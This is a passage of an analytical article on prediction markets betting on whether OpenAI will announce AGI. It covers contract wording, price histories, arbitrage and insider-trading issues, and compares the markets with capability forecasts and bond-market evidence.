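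The AGI contract could easily produce a similar split. Like "perform," "announce" is an ordinary verb that seems clear until someone does something that only partly fits it. If Kalshi treated a remark like Brockman's as it treated Cardi B's dancing, it could pay both sides at the market price without deciding whether the remark was an announcement. Polymarket's AGI rule doesn't allow this, because anything that isn't a Yes is a No. A trader who is narrowly wrong about the meaning of "announces" therefore loses the whole stake.

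### What a clearer rule would say

Polymarket could fix much of this in a few sentences. A better rule would list who can speak for OpenAI, for example its website and official accounts, its board, its chief executive and its president. It would require a statement that OpenAI has already built AGI. It would also specify whether a personal opinion is enough, whether a phrase like "AGI era" counts, and which source prevails if newspapers report a claim that OpenAI denies. These changes would barely inconvenience traders, and the one on personal opinions would have settled much of the Brockman case.

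Requiring particular words has a greater drawback. Suppose Altman told an interviewer in December that the machine OpenAI was founded to build is now running in its data centers. Most listeners would understand that he meant AGI, and newspapers would report that OpenAI had announced it. Under a rule as strict as Kalshi's, the contract might still resolve to No because he never used the term. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a regular column on prediction markets, describes bettors who predict an event correctly but lose on a technicality in the rules.

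A list of qualifying phrases would quite likely miss an announcement of AGI, because OpenAI's leaders have been moving away from the word. Altman says people at the company talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Anyone drafting an OpenAI speech could also see from the list exactly which words would trigger a payout. Kalshi's any-company contract bars people with material non-public information from trading, but a company could still choose its words with the contract in mind.

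A reasonable compromise would be to accept any wording and, if it is ambiguous, go by the speaker's answer to a direct question. Brockman got such a question on 3 September and didn't say yes, so his remarks would not have counted. But this rule depends on a reporter asking. If an executive made a sincere but ambiguous claim and nobody followed up, the people who had bet on Yes would still lose.

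## What the prices say about when AGI will arrive

The Polymarket price is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because it depends as much on what OpenAI's executives choose to say as on what the company builds, and very few people trade the contract. In late 2025, when The Information suggested that prediction markets may hold clues about AGI's arrival, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026.

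### The price of the 2026 contract

Most of the recorded prices for the first half of 2026 lie between 12 and 19 cents. The table combines figures from Polymarket, ClearMarket and Solflare with the two sites' prices on 17 June.

| Date in 2026 | Yes on Polymarket | Yes on Kalshi, same deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | – | 15 cents |
| 25 April | 19 cents | – |
| 11 May | 12.5 cents | – |
| 18 May | 14 cents | – |
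| Early June | 12 cents | – |
| 17 June | 13 cents | 5 cents |

In the 91 days to 17 June, the Polymarket price ranged from 10 to 33 cents. The available prices end on 17 June, eleven weeks before Brockman's briefing on 3 September, so they don't show whether traders thought his remarks might count.

A Yes share cost 19 cents two days before OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, and 12.5 cents two weeks after. The fall fits the argument that OpenAI had lost its best reason to declare AGI. It may also mean nothing, since traders sometimes bet only a few dollars a day that spring.

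A year earlier, traders had thought an announcement much more likely. In early 2025 Polymarket gave a 27% chance of one by the end of that year and Kalshi 24%, according to *Forecasting AGI*, a post that compares all the AGI markets its author could find. AI models improved a great deal during 2025, yet the chance for the following year started at about half that level. If the price had depended only on the technology, it should have gone up. Traders had probably learned that OpenAI could keep releasing better models without calling any of them AGI. OpenAI had already done so with GPT-5. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release resolved to No.

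### Why the price is not the chance of AGI

OpenAI could announce AGI because it has built one, or it could announce AGI without having built one. The chance of an announcement is the sum of the two:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Here "AGI" means a system that OpenAI has built by the deadline and that meets the trader's own definition. The price gives only the overall probability of an announcement, and very different beliefs can produce the same probability. For example, a trader who doubts that AGI is near but thinks OpenAI is prone to hype could arrive at the same figure as one who thinks AGI may well be near but expects OpenAI to be careful about saying so.

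| | The doubter | The believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI has AGI by the deadline | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of an announcement if it does | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | 9% | 2% |
| Total chance of an announcement | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| Chance that an announcement would be true | 38% | 91% |

The believer and the doubter would both consider 13 cents a fair price, although the believer thinks AGI is four times as likely as the doubter does. If OpenAI did announce AGI, the believer would be fairly sure the company was right, while the doubter would still think it was probably wrong. If the year ended without an announcement, the believer would still put the chance that OpenAI had AGI at 32%, and the doubter would put it at about 6%.

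Trading in early 2025 suggests that the possibility of a false announcement can raise the contract's price a lot. *Forecasting AGI* lists a 14% chance on Manifold that any developer would achieve AGI in 2025. Even if OpenAI had been certain to be that developer and to announce it, this would explain only 14 of Polymarket's 27 points. The other 13 would have to come from the 86% of cases without AGI, which implies at least a 15% chance (13/86) that OpenAI would announce AGI in those cases. The calculation is rough, because the two sites have different traders and Manifold's use play money. *Forecasting AGI* also says it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI announced AGI to hype its technology.

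The price has been harder to interpret since September 2026, because a trader who agrees with Jensen Huang that Astra is AGI would put P(AGI) at 100%. That trader is betting only on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before the deadline.

### Kalshi's contracts for later years

Kalshi's contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI have several deadlines, so their prices can show when traders expect an announcement. On 17 June 2026, the prices implied a 5% chance of an announcement before 2027, 29% before 2028 and 45% before 2030.

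The 24-point difference between 29% and 5% is the chance that the announcement comes during 2027. If 2026 passes without an announcement, which has a 95% chance, the chance for 2027 becomes about 25% (24 divided by 95). If 2027 also passes without one, the chance for 2028 and 2029 together is about 23% (16 divided by 71), or roughly 12% a year.

Traders therefore seemed to think an announcement was much more likely in 2027 than in any other year. They hadn't thought so in early April, when Solflare listed the same three contracts at 15%, 26% and 44%. Those prices imply a 15% chance in 2026, 13% in 2027 if there was no announcement earlier, and about 13% a year after that. One would expect such a steady rate from people who think an announcement is possible but have no idea when it will come. By June the chance for 2027 had almost doubled and the chance for 2026 had fallen by two-thirds, while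 the total up to 2030 had barely moved. Traders may have come to expect a delay of some months, or a few orders in a quiet market could have moved the prices.

Kalshi's 5% is also hard to reconcile with Polymarket's 13% on the same day for the same deadline. The rules could explain the gap, because Kalshi's are stricter about sources. If they explained all of it, more than half of Polymarket's price, 8 of the 13 points, would come from the chance of statements that count there but not on Kalshi, such as an executive's remark not published by OpenAI.

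A trader who thought the rules were equivalent could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for about 87. The pair costs about 92 cents and pays $1 whenever the two sites agree. But if Polymarket accepts a remark that Kalshi rejects, both shares pay nothing. The trade makes money on average only if the chance of that is below about 8%, and after September few traders would have been sure it was that low.

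### How far to trust the prices

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) says that both theory and practice support the idea that more bettors make a market more accurate. The AGI contract has very few bettors. Daily trading in the spring of 2026 ranged from a few dollars to about $130, and was $10 on 18 May. If Polymarket and ClearMarket count trades in the same way, there must also have been busier days, because total trading rose from $68,800 on 18 May to about $78,000 in early June.

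A small amount of trading can set the price. Struct's list of the latest 25 trades, from about 11 June, covers roughly six days and adds up to about $276. Half the trades were for around $2 or less, the smallest was for 16 cents, and two accounts made 14 of the 25. Yes traded at 11.5 to 13 cents, so a daily move of a cent or so probably reflects who happened to be trading rather than news about OpenAI.

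Astral Codex Ten argues that interest is low because many important questions about AI, such as whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, take years to settle or are hard to judge, and bettors can make money much faster on sports. Even within AI, traders prefer quicker bets. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025, more than a hundred times what the 2026 AGI contract drew in its first seven months.

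Traders also give up interest while they wait. Someone who bought No at 87 cents on 17 June had to leave the money there until the end of the year. In a savings account at 4% interest, it would have earned about 2 cents. Unless the site pays interest on open positions, buying No therefore beats saving only for a trader who puts the chance of an announcement below about 11%. A trader who thinks the chance is 12% has no reason to correct a price of 13 cents. For the same reason, Yes could stay at 2 cents even if everybody was certain that OpenAI would not announce AGI.

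The effect is larger for later deadlines. No on Kalshi's "before 2030" contract cost about 55 cents in June, and 4% interest on that until the end of 2029 comes to almost 8 cents. If Kalshi paid no interest on the money, No would be worth buying only if a trader put the chance of an announcement below about 37%, rather than the 45% implied by the price.

Some listed prices are inconsistent with each other. On 23 September 2026, Kalshi listed Yes at 77 cents on an announcement of AGI by any company before October 2028, but at 46 cents on one before January 2031. Any announcement that meets the 2028 deadline also meets the 2031 deadline, so the later contract can't be worth less.

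If both quotes had been live, a trader could have bought Yes on the 2031 contract for 46 cents and No on the 2028 contract for 23 cents, a total of 69 cents. If a company announces AGI before October 2028, the Yes share pays $1. If no company announces it before 2031, the No share pays $1. If the announcement comes between the two deadlines, both shares pay, for $2 in total. The trader would make at least 31 cents on the 69 cents spent, before fees, within about two years.

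People look for trades like that, many of them using software. The prices were still far apart, which suggests that nobody could trade at them, most likely because at least one was the price of an old trade and not a current offer. The 77 cents may date from the excitement after Astra's launch, but that is a guess. 77% can't be treated as the market's forecast without checking the offers to buy and sell at that moment.

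Some traders may also know in advance whether OpenAI will announce AGI. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. An OpenAI employee who had seen a draft announcement could buy Yes at 13 cents and be almost sure of receiving $1. But the contract is too small for this to pay well. The orders waiting on it in June were worth about $9,100, so an insider's large purchase would have pushed up the price, and the sudden jump might have revealed the secret.

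An OpenAI employee who knew that no announcement was planned could profit more easily than one who knew that an announcement was coming. The employee could buy No at 87 cents and earn 15% in six months without attracting any attention. OpenAI's senior executives control the outcome, so an executive who held No could win the bet by not announcing AGI.

Insider trading could make the price more or less accurate. It would bring in the best information anyone has, which an effective ban would keep out. But outsiders who suspect they are trading against OpenAI's staff have good reason to stay away, and this market is thin enough that losing many of them would make the price less accurate.

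### Forecasts that do not depend on OpenAI's words

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by AI "timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the point at which humans can no longer change course. A company's announcement is not among them, so forecasts of the technology itself are a better source for a date, although each uses its own definition.

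The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI capabilities. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Most definitions of AGI require less than that.

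Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

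They warn that their modeling, which they published quickly, may contain errors. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

These forecasts are compatible with Kalshi's 29% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2028, though they look much bolder. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of building AI that beats experts by then, and would announce AGI half the time if it had such a system and 8% of the time if it didn't, the formula gives 29%. The Kalshi price is also from June, five months before the METR report changed many minds.

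Metaculus asks when a developer will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system must meet set criteria, so a company calling it "AGI" isn't enough. *Forecasting AGI* describes some of these criteria: an average of at least 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, at least 90% on a set of coding problems at the first attempt, and certain robotics skills. The robotics requirement could push the date well past the point when AI can do any intellectual job.

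In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. An easier question, about a "weakly general" system, had a median of September 2027. The median on the stricter question has moved a lot, from around the middle of 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 that October, then back to 2030.

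Manifold's forecasts have swung even more. Traders in its *AGI When?* market bet play money on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human in conversation. The expected year went from 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 by May. Nothing happened in AI in those two months that would justify a ten-year delay. The expected year is an average, so a few bets on very late dates can move it a long way.

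The evidence with the most money behind it comes from the bond market. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. By Halperin's rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% annual growth, real rates would be near 10%.

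Real interest rates are nowhere near the level they would reach if investors expected AGI soon. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to the big technology companies' spending on AI. But he also cites a study by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. That would suggest the releases disappointed investors. Halperin expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

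Interest rates measure expected economic growth rather than when AGI will arrive. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition and take years to affect the economy, because of regulation or a shortage of chips and electricity. Investors who worried that AI would cause a disaster might also move into government bonds, which would lower yields and could mask any rise caused by hopes of growth.

Still, the bond market is a more serious challenge to the AI Futures Project's forecast than anything on Polymarket. AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 should raise growth greatly, and in September investors with vast sums at stake were not betting on such growth. They may have been slow to understand what was happening inside the AI companies. Halperin made his argument two months before the AI Futures Project revised its forecast, so we can't tell from his figures whether METR's findings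 have changed investors' minds.
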